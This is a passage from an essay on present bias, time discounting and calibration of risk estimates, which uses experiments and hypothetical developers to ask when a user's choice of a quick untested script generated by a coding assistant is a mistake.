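Steep impatience in a survey or experiment may therefore reflect poor calculation rather than a preference or a temptation. This matters because a choice counts as a mistake if the user would have chosen differently had they known *and understood* the later cost. A developer who knows about the 20 hours but can't work out what they are worth today may be almost as far from meeting that condition as D.

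The experiments by Enke and colleagues were about money, and the long delays were hypothetical, though a version with real food-delivery vouchers showed the same link between discounting and doubt. Calculation errors explain the shape of the discounting better than its overall level, so a person can miscalculate and also be truly impatient. They also tested whether choices changed when both payments moved further into the future, and found a smaller present bias that calculation errors could not explain.

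As a rough comparison for the script, one could move the later cost to the same week as the saving, with both before the deadline, and ask whether the user would accept a 90% chance of 20 hours' work to save 5. A user who says yes has misjudged the numbers or likes the gamble, rather than discounting the future.

### Why some comparisons are harder than others

*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) gives a formula for how hard people will find a comparison. Two options are easy to compare if one is much better, or if they are so similar that there is little to trade off. The formula divides the difference in value between the options by a measure of how dissimilar they are. The result is 1 when there is no trade-off, and close to 0 when large advantages on each side nearly cancel out.

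For a choice between *a* hours of work now and *b* hours one period later, the formula becomes

ease = |a − δ · b| / [(1 − δ) · a + δ · |b − a|]

We can apply this to the script, treating the expected 18 hours as certain. D has a δ of 1, so the ease is 13/13 = 1, and the comparison is trivial once D knows about the later cost. B has a δ of 0.25, so the values differ by only half an hour, the dissimilarity is 7, and the ease is about 0.07. B can be fully informed and still find this choice very hard, although by B's own weights the wrong choice would lose only half an hour.

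People answer less consistently when options are hard to compare. In an experiment with 1,097 choices between payments over up to two years, Shubatt and Yang sometimes asked the same person the same question twice. People contradicted themselves about 5% of the time on the easiest questions and about four times as often on the hardest. This complicates the disclosure test in close cases like B's. If B turns the script down after hearing about the 20 hours, the information may have changed B's mind, or B may have answered differently the second time anyway. The light bulb experiment used a control group to account for this, which an assistant talking to one user doesn't have.

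How a question is asked also affects the answer. When Shubatt and Yang asked people how much money today was worth as much as a delayed payment, they found the usual hyperbolic pattern. When they asked other people how long a delay would make a larger payment worth the same as a given sum today, the pattern reversed. They attribute this to people drifting towards the middle of the range of answers they see when a comparison is hard. They claim only that the usual questions may exaggerate hyperbolic discounting, not that all of it is an error. For the same reason, an assistant that asks whether 10, 20 or 40 hours of later work would be too much shouldn't treat the answer "20" as strong evidence of the user's limit.

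Their model also predicts that a comparison gets easier when the differences fall in fewer time periods. That is a reason to give the user one total for the later work rather than a list of small jobs spread over the year. But a total treats every hour as equally valuable, so the user still needs to know when the work would fall.

### Costs that a non-programmer cannot see

D could have noticed the missing tests, but many people who now make software with AI could not. *Lost in Code Generation* (Cito and Bork, 2025) compares them with the engineers who used to build prototypes. Those engineers generally knew what they had put off, such as checking users' input or securing the data. A non-programmer sees a polished application that runs and may assume it is finished, unaware of risks that an engineer would have accepted knowingly.

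Cito and Bork's main example is Leonel Acevedo, who built an online subscription service with AI tools without writing any code and found paying customers. Attackers then got around the subscription checks, ran up charges on his access keys for other services, and put junk in the database. Cito and Bork offer this as an illustration, not as evidence of how common such failures are, but it shows how little Acevedo could have learned about the product's security from seeing that it worked.

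Working code can easily be insecure. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites a benchmark in which attackers could exploit roughly half of the AI-generated server programs that worked correctly. Newer models may do better, but a user who doesn't know to ask for security still gets whatever level of security the model provides by default. Ordinary checks may not reveal problems either. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of earlier research, notes that generated code can call functions that don't exist, and that basic tests may miss the resulting errors.

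Reading the code does little to protect beginners. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) cites a study in which students on a first programming course succeeded at only 32.5% of tasks that tested whether they understood AI-generated code. People with no training probably do worse. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) puts their chance of spotting a security flaw at "effectively zero". It infers this from how poorly non-programmers communicate with AI coding tools, and nobody measured it directly, but it is hard to see how they would spot such a flaw.

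Some users know that the code they accept may be flawed. Fawzy and colleagues collected 518 accounts of "vibe coding", which means describing software in plain language and accepting the code with little review. The accounts came from 101 blogs, articles and similar sources, and covered both professionals and beginners. Most of these users thought the code was fast to make but flawed, and many skipped testing anyway. That doesn't show that they accepted the risk, because a user can know that generated code tends to have flaws without knowing that strangers can read their customers' addresses. Users who know only the general risk can't judge how large the cost will be or who will bear it.

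The disclosure test therefore needs different wording for the shop owner, who can weigh "Anyone who guesses the web address can see your customers' bookings" but not the equally true "There is no server-side authorization." The assistant may not know about every flaw either, in which case the most it can honestly disclose is that nobody has checked the part that protects customers' details. If the owner then goes ahead, they have accepted an unknown risk, which is a weaker kind of informed choice than E's.

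### Signs that a user has understood

An assistant can often look for evidence of understanding in what the user has already said. None of the following signs is conclusive.

- The user sounds confident. Enke and colleagues found that people who were sure of their valuations came closer to discounting at a steady rate, but those people had all the facts in front of them. Confidence is a poor guide to hidden defects. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* describes an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure.
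- The user repeats the cost correctly. This shows that they read it. The light bulb quiz suggests that many people can type the right number and not hold on to it for the rest of a short study.
- The user mentions a specific shortcut before the assistant does, for example by saying that tests can wait. They have clearly noticed that shortcut. They may have no idea that the script also drops rows without explanation, and "tests can wait" may be a habit and not a judgment about this script.
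- The user is an experienced programmer. They could probably find the problem if they looked, but they may not have looked. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research in which developers rated generated code as more secure than code written by people, despite evidence to the contrary.
- The user asks how long a fix would take later, or who would have to do it. This is a good sign that they are weighing the cost. Its absence means less, because someone who already knows the answer has no reason to ask.
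- The user gives a reason that depends on the facts, such as "I'd do it properly if this were going to stay in use". That suggests they know what the cost depends on. They may still be wrong about how long the code will stay, and people can also make up a good reason after they have decided.
- The user changes the request to deal with the cost, perhaps by keeping the quick script but asking for a comment on why it drops rows. This is probably the best sign on the list, because it is hard to do without understanding the problem. It can still mislead if the assistant suggested the change and the user merely agreed.

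## Testing for present bias

Telling D about the later work might change D's mind, but it won't change C's, because C already knows about the 20 hours and takes the script anyway. If C is making a mistake, the evidence has to come from what C wants at other times.

C's choice suggests present bias because C would have chosen differently a week ahead, not because C discounts the later work heavily. B discounts more heavily, counting an expected 18 hours as 4.5 while C counts 8 as 4, but would have made the same choice a week ahead.

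### The same choice a week earlier

On the afternoon itself, C compares the 5 hours saved with the 8 hours of later work, which β halves to 4, and accepts. A week before, β would have halved both amounts, so the later work would still have outweighed the saving and C would have refused.

B has no present bias, so B compares 5 hours with 4.5 on either date and accepts both times. (The extra week makes both sides count for slightly less, in the same proportion.) Of the six users, only C reverses:

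| User | Later cost set against 5 hours, on the day | Later cost set against 5 hours, a week ahead | Choice on the day | Choice a week ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 hours | 2 hours | Accept | Accept |
| B | 4.5 hours | 4.5 hours | Accept | Accept |
| C | 4 hours | 8 hours | Accept | Refuse |
| D | 0 hours | 0 hours | Accept | Accept |
| E | 4 hours | 4 hours | Accept | Accept |
| F | 4 hours | 4 hours | Accept | Accept |

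The early question has to be about the same afternoon, with the same deadline. If someone asked B about an ordinary afternoon next month, B might well refuse to give up an expected 18 hours for 5, then accept when facing a deadline. That would look like a reversal, but it would only mean that B's time is worth more before a deadline.

A single pair of answers can also miss present bias. C reverses only if the script saves between 4 and 8 hours. If it saved 3, C would refuse on both dates, and if it saved 9, C would accept on both. A better test is to find the smallest saving for which C would take the script, once in advance and once on the day. C would answer 8 hours in advance and 4 hours on the day, and dividing 4 by 8 gives C's β, 0.5. This calculation doesn't require knowing δ, p or the 20 hours, because they scale both answers by the same factor as long as none of them changes during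 the week.

*Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015) explains that estimating β and δ requires both choices between now and later, which depend heavily on β, and choices between two future dates, which depend mainly on δ.

### When impatience is too steep to be steady

O'Donoghue and Rabin also think that a reversal isn't always necessary to show present bias. Suppose we know only that someone cares 1% more about today than tomorrow. If they discounted every day at that rate, they would care roughly 40 times as much about today as about a year from now (1/0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 39). O'Donoghue and Rabin say nobody is that impatient. They conclude that any noticeable impatience over a short delay is evidence of present bias, since a steady rate that explains it would imply absurd impatience over long delays.

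With a δ of 0.5, F would give work ten years away about a thousandth of the weight F gives work today. Few people discount everything that steeply, so a user who seems to be F may be C instead, or may have a reason for hurrying that nobody has noticed.

The same arithmetic isn't evidence of present bias in B's case, although the result looks odd there too. If B cut the weight of later work to a quarter for every further year, 20 hours of work three years away would count as about 19 minutes. But B's discount comes from the deadline, which will have passed long before then. O'Donoghue and Rabin worry that economists are too quick to attribute behaviour to present bias when it comes from people's tastes or constraints.

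Direr (2020), in *Bringing present bias back to the present*, accepts the argument for delays of a day or a week but finds it less compelling for a month. The argument also depends on the discounting formula. A discount of 0.1% a day compounds to 44% a year if the rate is constant. If impatience instead declines smoothly as the delay grows, the same daily discount implies annual rates of 36% over one year and only 18% over five. The argument is weak for the script because its maintenance comes a year later. Testing whether a developer who gives little weight to next year's work is present-biased requires asking the developer twice.

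### Experiments that ask twice

Researchers first looked for present bias mostly by offering people money at different dates. Money is a poor test because people can save and borrow it. Someone who takes $100 today needn't spend it today, so the choice may depend on their bank balance rather than on how they feel about waiting. Choices about when to work avoid this problem because people can't store effort the way they store money.

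In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) tested for present bias by having Berkeley participants schedule tedious work. The tasks were copying out blurry strings of Greek letters and clearing rows in Tetris, and each took a little under a minute. In the first week, participants divided tasks between the second and third weeks at five exchange rates. At one rate, each task done in the second week removed one and a half from the third. In the second week, they made the same choices again without seeing their earlier answers. The researchers then picked one choice at random from both weeks, and participants had to do the work it specified. Everyone who finished received $100 in the seventh week, so putting off work didn't delay the pay. Participants also did ten tasks of each kind before every decision, so they knew both times how dull the work was.

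The 80 participants in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.59 tasks to the earlier date when they chose in advance, but only 24.12, about 9% fewer, when they chose on that date. Augenblick and colleagues estimate a β of 0.888 for work. When most of the same people divided cash between dates, the estimate was 0.974, or 0.988 using only the choices with a three-week delay. People's β for work had almost no correlation with their β for money (−0.05), so a user who is patient with savings may still put off an afternoon of testing.

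These numbers suggest that C is an extreme case. A user with a β of 0.888 would count C's expected 8 hours as 7.1 and refuse the script on both dates. Such a user would reverse only if the script saved between 7.1 and 8 hours, so present bias would change only close decisions for typical participants. But participants varied a good deal. By the researchers' measure, 56% were present-biased about work, while 29% showed the opposite pattern and took on more work when the day came.

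C may be less unusual than this. In the Berkeley experiment, each choice made on the day had only a 9% chance of counting, and people may find it easier not to postpone work when they probably won't have to do it. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) tested this with 180 workers from an online job marketplace. On a Monday they divided 360 small counting tasks between that Wednesday and the next, and on the first Wednesday they chose again. In the standard version, where each choice had a 10% chance of counting, Reddinger estimates a β of 0.895, almost exactly the Berkeley figure. When workers knew their Wednesday choice would count, the estimate fell to 0.281.

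Clicking "accept" on a script is closer to the second version because the hours saved are immediate and certain. With a β of 0.281, C would count the expected 8 hours as 2.2, so any saving between 2.2 and 8 hours would produce a reversal.

The exact figure is unreliable. Its standard error is 0.19, so values from about zero to 0.65 are all plausible. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, Reddinger (2024) estimated β at 0.581 when the choice was certain to count and 1.009 in the standard version. The later analysis estimates people's patience and their dislike of long sessions from the standard version alone, then uses those estimates for the other groups. The gap between certain and uncertain choices appears in both analyses, but its size depends on the statistical method.

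The change in certainty does not seem to explain the shift. In the "certain" group, Monday's choice had a 50% chance of counting and Wednesday's was sure to count. But in another group both choices had a 50% chance, and the estimate was 0.336, nearly as low. Workers in both groups made choices at all five exchange rates, but they knew that only the choice at one particular rate could count. Having a single real decision may be enough to make the work feel close.

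Reddinger also reports what happened when Keren and Roelofsma delayed both payments in their experiment. When the smaller payment was immediate, 82% of people took it, but only 37% did when both payments were 26 weeks further away. When each payment had a 50% chance of arriving, the delay made much less difference, reducing the share who took the smaller payment from 39% to 33%. The payments were hypothetical, but the pattern is similar.

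A casual survey question may make users seem less present-biased than they are when they click. The advance question needn't come very early. Reddinger asked only two days ahead, and cites research by Augenblick in which a two-day gap captured most of the bias.

### People who expect to change their minds

A present-biased person may or may not foresee the reversal. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied this by comparing payday borrowers' predictions of their own future borrowing with what happened. Payday loans are small, expensive and due at the next paycheck. The sample was 1,205 borrowers at 41 lending centres in Indiana, according to J-PAL's *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions*. The least experienced quarter underestimated how likely they were to borrow again. The other three quarters were right on average, contrary to what 103 experts on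 payday lending and behavioural economics had expected.

But correct predictions don't rule out present bias. In a second test, the researchers offered borrowers an incentive to stay out of debt and measured how much they valued it. Suppose the incentive is $100 for not borrowing, and someone expects a 60% chance of earning it. If they trust themselves to make the right decision later, the offer is worth at most $60 to them. If they would give up $70 for it, they must also value the extra motivation not to borrow. Allcott and colleagues found that borrowers would pay a significant premium of this kind, which they show implies that the borrowers saw themselves as time-inconsistent.

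This helps interpret what developers say about their own plans. If C says "I'll add the tests next week" and never does, C is probably naive, or at least too optimistic. But a developer who says "I know I'll never clean this up" and takes the script may be just as present-biased, only more experienced. The prediction tests self-knowledge, and having self-knowledge doesn't make the choice wrong or the loan a bad idea. In the model that Allcott and colleagues fitted to these borrowers, banning payday loans left people worse off than the existing rules did, although limits on repeat borrowing might have helped.

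People who foresee a reversal may try to prevent it, as C did by setting up a check to block untested code. Economists call this commitment, and it is attractive evidence because people who trusted their later selves would have no need to restrict their later choices. In the fourth week of their experiment, Augenblick and colleagues let participants choose whether their advance plan or their choice on the day would be more likely to count. When this was free, 59% favoured the advance plan, and these were largely the people who had reversed earlier. They had cut the earlier date's work by an average of 3.58 tasks when that date arrived, compared with 0.89 for everyone else.

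In a workplace experiment reported in *Self-Control at Work*, Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) offered workers a contract that penalized low output and paid nothing extra for high output. The contract could only cost them money, yet some workers chose it and produced more as a result. Workers who responded most to the contract also tended to work harder as payday approached, and this link grew stronger with experience.

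But choosing a commitment is weaker evidence of present bias than it seems. At Berkeley, 91% of participants gave up the commitment once it cost 25 cents, and 90% accepted it when they were paid 25 cents, which suggests that most of them had no strong view. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered people contracts for going to the gym more and contracts for going less, and many of those who took the first kind also took the second. No consistent plan explains both choices, so some people probably sign up because someone offered them a contract, or because they misjudge what it is worth.

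O'Donoghue and Rabin add that some apparent commitments are ordinary mistakes. A shopper who keeps buying small packets of crisps at a higher price per gram may be trying to limit how many they eat, or may believe each time that one small packet will be enough.

Deadlines are a particularly doubtful case. A study by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that evenly spaced deadlines helped people to stop procrastinating. Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the study in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* and found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on performance. In *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2019) show theoretically that if the cost of a task varies randomly from day to day with no trend, even someone who is present-biased and knows it will never want an earlier deadline.

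A deadline can help if the task is getting harder, and technical debt often gets harder to fix as people build on it. Adapting an example from Heidhues and Strack, suppose that cleaning up a script takes 9 hours this week, 10 next week and 15 the week after, and that the developer has a β of 0.5 and no other discounting. This week, the developer would rather wait. Next week, 10 hours now will look worse than 15 hours later, which count as 7.5, so the developer will wait again and end up working 15 hours. With a deadline at the end of next week, the developer would do the job in 10 hours. This week, those 10 hours count as 5 and the 15 hours count as 7.5, so a developer who foresees the problem would want the deadline.

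The lack of a commitment doesn't rule out present bias either. Ericson and Laibson note that pure commitment is rare in markets and that people usually pay little for it, even in experiments designed to find demand for it. People who are naive about their present bias see no need for commitment, and others may want to stay free to respond to surprises.

### Good reasons for a reversal

The most obvious innocent cause is new information, as when C discovers that the careful job will take 9 extra hours instead of 5. C's circumstances can also change while the facts about the job stay the same, as when a colleague falls ill or C has to fix a customer's system that afternoon. The Nigerian households who changed their choices after losing income are another example of changed circumstances.

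Ericson and Laibson separate such cases from true inconsistency by asking what people want in each situation that might arise. Someone who plans to exercise tomorrow and then twists an ankle changes their choice, but they would have said all along that they didn't want to exercise on a twisted ankle. Ericson and Laibson suggest asking about this directly and making clear that the answer isn't binding. One could ask C on Monday, "If something urgent comes up on Wednesday, do you still want the tests?" If C says no, then dropping the tests for an urgent job on Wednesday is part of the plan. If C says yes and drops them anyway, the urgent job doesn't explain the change.

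Distrust is harder to spot because it can produce the same choices as present bias. Suppose a manager offers a developer 5 hours off this afternoon or 8 hours off next month, and the developer thinks the manager forgets half of all such promises. The developer takes the afternoon, because a certain 5 hours beats a 50% chance of 8, which is worth 4 on average. If the manager had made the offer a week earlier, both options would have been promises, so the developer would have compared 2.5 hours with 4 and chosen to wait. These are C's numbers, with the chance that the manager remembers in place of β, but this developer is perfectly patient. The Berkeley researchers tried to prevent such doubts by fixing the working dates and paying everyone at the end.

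A developer may abandon a maintenance plan without being present-biased. They may plan to do careful work because the company has promised a quieter quarter in which to benefit from it, then cut corners because such promises have failed before. In that case, asking why they expect to be worse off by waiting is more useful than measuring their impatience.

Optimism falls between an innocent cause of inconsistency and a mistake. A developer who always expects Wednesday to be free will keep planning careful work for Wednesdays and keep dropping it. Circumstances really do change each time, but the change is predictable. Gibson reports an experiment that separates optimism from present bias by telling people about their own past choices and watching how they respond. The results rule out present bias as the only source of inconsistency and are consistent with optimism. They also suggest that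 seeing one's own record can reduce procrastination. C, for example, might be told that the last six "free" Wednesdays each brought an urgent request. If C then plans less testing for Wednesdays, the old plan was the mistake, and the quick script may have been right.

Finally, people can change their minds in either direction. Direr points to studies in which people switched towards the *later* reward as the date approached, especially with money. Present bias can't explain those switches, so anyone counting reversals should count both kinds.

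### Leaving things until the deadline

Often nobody has asked people about their choice in advance, and the only record is of when they acted. Heidhues and Strack prove that this timing alone can't show that someone procrastinated. For example, a developer who has five days to add tests before a release and usually adds them on the last day isn't necessarily procrastinating. Researchers have drawn a similar conclusion from timing when they classified people who pick a health plan close to the deadline as procrastinators.

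In the model, a person has to do a task once before a deadline. How unpleasant or rewarding the task would be varies from day to day, and each day the person does it if doing it then is good enough compared with waiting. An observer knows the exact probability that the person will do the task on each day if they haven't already, which is more than anyone could learn from real data. But the observer can't see how unpleasant or rewarding the task would have been on any given day.

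Even a perfectly patient person will often leave such a task until late. Suppose they have five days, the value of doing the task on any given day is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and they must do it on day five if they haven't already. On day four, waiting means accepting whatever value day five brings, which is 0 on average, so they do the task if its value that day is above 0, a 50% chance. On day three, waiting is worth more, 0.25 on average, because they can still skip a bad day four. The chance that day three's value is higher than that is 37.5%. The same reasoning gives about 30% on day two and 26% on day one. So even without present bias, a person who hasn't yet done the task becomes more likely to do it each day as the deadline approaches.

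The theorem generalizes this. Heidhues and Strack show that if the chance of finishing never falls as the deadline gets closer, then for essentially any β and δ, some spread of good and bad days would produce exactly that pattern, provided that the person either foresees their present bias perfectly or doesn't foresee it at all. The observer therefore can't rule out β = 1 or β = 0.5, however much data arrives. People delay both because they dislike working now and because tomorrow may be easier, and the observer can attribute more of the delay to either reason by assuming a different spread of good and bad days.

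In one example, two people have ten days to pay a parking fine before a $5 penalty. One has a β of 1 and the other a β of 0.7, and their costs of paying vary in different ways. Their chances of paying differ by less than one percentage point on every day, and are just above 50% on the last day.

Researchers usually handle this problem by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of costs, and the answer depends on the shape they assume. Heidhues and Strack took the patient person with five days and estimated β as an analyst might. Their analyst knew the exact chances of finishing, the true δ, and the correct average and spread of the daily values, and had to guess only the shape. The true β was 1, but the estimate was about 0.82 with a normal distribution, about 0.76 with a logistic one, and 0.56 to 0.57 with an extreme-value one. The normal distribution fitted so well that an analyst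 with real data would have had little reason to doubt it, and would have concluded that a perfectly consistent person was present-biased and naive about it.

More data of the same kind doesn't help, but one could ask the developer each evening how much they would pay to have someone else finish the tests immediately. If the developer is waiting for a quiet day, the amount should rise quickly as the release approaches, because there are fewer chances left to get one. If they simply prefer not to work today, it should rise more slowly. Asking how much they would pay for a later deadline works the same way.

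Estimating β precisely takes many such answers. In the five-day example, an analyst who knows that δ is 1 and learns what waiting is worth on each day can only place β between 0.82 and 1.28. With 20 days, the analyst can estimate β closely. But if δ is also unknown, the analyst can't rule out a β of 0.84 even with 20 days.

Heidhues and Strack think present bias may well be a major cause of last-minute work. Their result applies to records of when people complete a task. An experiment like the one at Berkeley avoids the problem because it records what the same people wanted in advance, for the same day and the same work.

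### Standing rules and last-minute requests

A coding assistant sometimes has a record of that kind without running an experiment. Many software projects keep written rules for contributors, and developers write standing instructions for their assistants, such as "every script needs tests". Suppose C wrote that rule in March and in June asks for a script without tests. In March, the effort and benefits of testing were both in the future, but in June the effort is immediate. The March rule roughly corresponds to the choice made a week ahead, and the June request to the choice made on the day.

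The comparison is fair only if C wrote the rule or at least agreed with it. If C's manager wrote it, the two instructions may show only that C and the manager disagree. The rule also has to cover the case at hand. Someone who writes "every script needs tests" may be thinking only of code that will stay in use, not of a script that merges two lists once. An assistant can ask whether C meant the rule to apply here, but C will be answering when an exception is most convenient. It would be better to ask about exceptions while C is writing the rule, for example whether it should hold when a release is due the same day.

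An automated check that blocks untested code is stronger evidence than a written rule if C went to the trouble of setting it up. If C then asks the assistant to switch it off, the assistant can see both a commitment and an attempt to escape it. But many checks come with a project template, so C may never have chosen this one.

A single conflict between C's plan and C's later choice is weak evidence of present bias, because people contradict themselves on close questions even when nothing has changed, as Shubatt and Yang found. The assistant would need to see repeated conflicts and check whether they mostly go in one direction. Suppose C plans tests for ten scripts and drops them on the day for eight. If C also often adds tests to scripts that weren't supposed to have them, C is probably undecided. If C never does, present bias becomes more likely, but so does optimism about how long the tests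 will take. Comparing C's time estimates with the actual hours would help tell those two apart.

The assistant should also look at when C drops the tests. If C drops them only when a release is due the same day, C may be like B, whose hours really are worth more before a deadline. If C also drops them on afternoons with nothing urgent to do, that explanation fails. A request made on a quiet afternoon is therefore better evidence of present bias than one made under a deadline, even though the conflict with the project's rules is easiest to notice under a deadline.

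## Judging whether the accepted risk and time horizon are reasonable

A user may know about the later cost, make the same choice a week ahead, and still be wrong about the facts. User E accepts the script because E thinks there is only a one in five chance the code will still be in use next year. User B accepts it because B thinks an hour before the deadline is worth about four hours later. These are beliefs about the world, so either could be false.

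### The break-even probability

For someone who doesn't discount at all, the script is worth taking if it saves more hours than it can be expected to cost, which means S > p · C. Dividing by C gives the break-even probability:

p < S / C = 5 / 20 = 0.25

E's estimate of 0.2 is below this. If E is right, the expected later work is 4 hours and E gains 1.

Another user, G, also believes that p is 0.2, but anyone who knew the system well would say 0.6. G expects to gain an hour too, but at 0.6 the expected later work is 12 hours, so the expected result is a loss of 7 hours. E and G give the same reason and feel equally sure of it. G considered the risk, but the choice is still a mistake by the working standard, because G would turn the script down on learning how likely the cost is.

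The right probability is the one a well-informed person could have given at the time, because in hindsight every probability is either 0 or 1. G may have had a decent reason for saying 0.2, such as a colleague's promise to retire the system by spring, in which case G was mistaken but not careless.

Small errors in p don't matter much. If the true figure is 0.3, E loses one hour on average, which hardly justifies a long conversation. Substantial uncertainty about p matters more. If E thinks 0.2 and 0.6 are equally likely to be right, E should use the average, 0.4. The expected cost is then 8 hours, and E should refuse.

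C can also mislead, because it has to be an average and people tend to think of the usual case. Suppose a surviving script normally takes 5 hours to deal with, but one in twenty has corrupted customer records and takes 300. The average is about 20 hours, but a user who pictures only the usual 5 will think the script is certain to be worthwhile.

### One bad outcome and many

If E's code survives and E has to spend the 20 hours, that is some evidence, but not proof, that E chose badly. E estimated a 0.2 probability of survival. If the true probability is 0.6, survival is three times as likely. An observer who started out nine to one confident in E's estimate should still favour it, but only by three to one.

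A longer record gives much more evidence about whether E's estimates are accurate. If E accepts ten scripts and estimates that each has a 0.2 chance of surviving, about two should survive. The chance that five or more survive is 3% if E's estimates are right, but 83% if the true probability is 0.6. Forecasters call someone's estimates calibrated when, for example, the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time.

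The ten scripts have to be reasonably independent. If they all belong to one project and the company cancels it, they disappear together, and E has learned about only one event. The record also has to include the scripts that nobody touched again. The developer has to deal with scripts that survive and cause trouble but easily forgets the others, so a record built from repair requests would make every shortcut look like an error.

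Estimates can be well calibrated overall and still lead to bad choices. Suppose E gives every script a 20% chance of surviving. A fifth of E's scripts run in production systems and have a 60% chance of surviving, while the rest are one-off jobs with a 10% chance. The average is exactly 20%, so E looks well calibrated, but E still loses an average of 7 hours on each production script. Checking E's estimates separately for the two kinds of script would help.

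### Whether the deadline is worth the hours

B expects the script to save 5 hours but add 18 hours of later work, so reducing the risk of missing the deadline has to be worth at least the other 13 hours. Suppose the careful version would raise that risk from 10% to 60%. Missing the deadline would then have to be at least as bad as losing 26 ordinary hours, because the script reduces the chance of missing it by half. Losing a customer could easily be that bad, but moving an internal demonstration to Monday probably wouldn't be.

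B also assumes that the later work will fall in a quieter week. If B's team has a release every week, those hours will come before a deadline too, and each will be worth four ordinary hours. The discount then disappears, and B is giving up 18 hours later to save 5 now.

People may often be wrong to expect that they will have more time to spare later. Anderson, Parker and Tan (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI*, interviewed people who build software in several industries. Developers told them that managers rarely approve time for clearing technical debt, so they sneak the cleanup into other maintenance work. One senior developer described a loop in which nobody fixes the debt, the debt causes emergencies, and the emergencies leave no time to fix it. Someone caught in that loop should doubt that time will be easier to spare next year.

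### Projects that may end

Later costs also matter less if the project might end before they arise. Suppose user F counts an hour of work next year as half an hour now, and F's projects have a 50% chance of being cancelled within a year. If the code disappears with the project, half is the correct expected cost. But if F's estimate already includes a 40% chance of survival that accounts for cancellation, halving the cost again would count the same risk twice.

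A known, constant risk of cancellation has the same effect as a constant δ, but if the risk is constant and unknown, the discount rate falls over time. Suppose a developer joins a project that is equally likely to be fragile, with a 60% chance of ending each year, or stable, with a 10% chance. The chance that it lasts a year is 65%. If it does, it is probably stable, so the chance of surviving the second year is 75%, then 82% for the third and 86% for the fourth. A perfectly patient developer would therefore discount the first year by 35%, the second by 25%, and each later year by less.

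The biologist Peter Sozou published a general version of this argument in 1998. If the risk of an ending is constant but unknown, and its possible values follow an exponential distribution with an average of *k* per year, the chance of lasting *t* years is

1 / (1 + *k* · *t*)

This is the standard formula for hyperbolic discounting, and here it comes entirely from not knowing how risky the situation is. People often take such discounting as a sign of irrational impatience.

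Such a developer would look present-biased in a survey taken at one sitting, because they discount the first year most steeply, but asking again later would show that they are not. Today they think that a project that reaches its first anniversary has a 75% chance of reaching its second, and they will still think so on that anniversary, so they have no reason to change their plan.

Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin showed in 2005 that uncertainty can also produce real reversals. Suppose someone is choosing between a small reward and a larger one due later, and either might arrive early. While both are far off, the larger one is attractive because it has many chances to come early. By the time the smaller one is due, many of those chances have passed, so it may be sensible to switch to the smaller one. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that people's preferences may have evolved to suit situations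 like this. If so, people may also switch when the dates are fixed and this reason for switching doesn't apply.

Fagerholm and colleagues list other reasons why discounting might make sense at work, including staff turnover, project cycles and the way companies reward people. If a project ends, the later work disappears, but if a developer leaves, a colleague has to do it. A developer who expects to change jobs can discount their own future hours for that reason, but not the colleague's.

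People can also look ahead for too short a time. Suppose an untested script adds 4 hours of work in each year that the project survives, and this is the same project that might be fragile or stable. A developer who considers only the first year expects 2.6 hours of extra work and accepts the script to save 5 hours. Over five years the expected extra work is 8.7 hours, so a patient developer would refuse the script.

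### What developers ask of longer projects

The best-known evidence that developers discount the future comes from two surveys that asked how much work a software library would have to save to be worth adding. Participants answered first for a one-year project, the baseline, and then for projects of up to ten years.

Becker and colleagues turned each answer into an annual discount rate:

rate = ln(F / P) / *t*

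P is the expected saving a person wanted from the one-year project, F is the expected saving they wanted from the longer one, and *t* is "the time in years between the two options". One developer wanted thirty times as much from a two-year project as from a one-year project, while three others at the same company wanted the same total whatever the length. For most people, the annual rate fell as projects got longer.

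In the replication, Fagerholm and colleagues found the same pattern across 16 groups in six countries. They also gave each person a single score that doesn't assume a particular discounting formula. For each project length, they divided the person's one-year answer by the answer for that length, then measured the area under the plotted curve. A score of 9 means the person always wants the same total, and lower scores mean more discounting. The median was 2.46 for people with the narrowest professional experience, 4.26 for the middle group and 9 for the broadest. They concluded that many developers will prefer a small early benefit to a much larger late one, though they stress that the task has no correct answer.

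There is another way to read these answers, which neither paper works through. Suppose a developer wants the library to save 10 days for every year of the project. They ask for 10 days from a one-year project, 20 from a two-year project and 50 from a five-year one. They have a yearly target and needn't care less about later years at all. But the formula gives them a positive discount rate, ln N / (N − 1) for a project of N years:

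| Project length (N) | Total saving wanted, relative to one year | Rate if *t* = N − 1 | Rate if *t* = N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 3 years | 3 times | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 5 years | 5 times | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 10 years | 10 times | 0.26 | 0.23 |

Fagerholm and colleagues report median rates from the first study of 70% for two years and roughly 40% for five, almost exactly the figures in the third column. The match depends on *t* being N − 1, the natural way to count the years between a one-year and an N-year project. If the researchers used N instead, a rate of 70% would mean that the typical developer wanted four times as much from the two-year project, which a yearly target wouldn't explain.

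The area scores, which don't depend on *t*, support the same conclusion. Someone with a yearly target scores 2.43, which is both the median among the 29 participants in Germany and the score of the participant whose curve the paper prints as an example. The median for people with narrow experience is only slightly higher. Other sets of answers could produce the same area, so the match isn't proof, but it would be a strange coincidence.

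The formula also makes people seem to agree more about long projects than they do. Becker and colleagues note that rates converge towards low values at ten years. But the formula divides by nine years at that point, so even someone who wanted thirty times the baseline would get a rate of only 38%.

Some developers did think in yearly terms. One wrote that the library had to give the days back "at least over every year". Becker and colleagues noticed that some people had assumed the savings were yearly, and concluded that real discounting might be even stronger than they had measured. That may be right for people who gave a yearly figure when the question asked for a total. But people who multiplied a yearly target by the length of the project may not have been discounting at all, even though the survey counted their answers as discounting.

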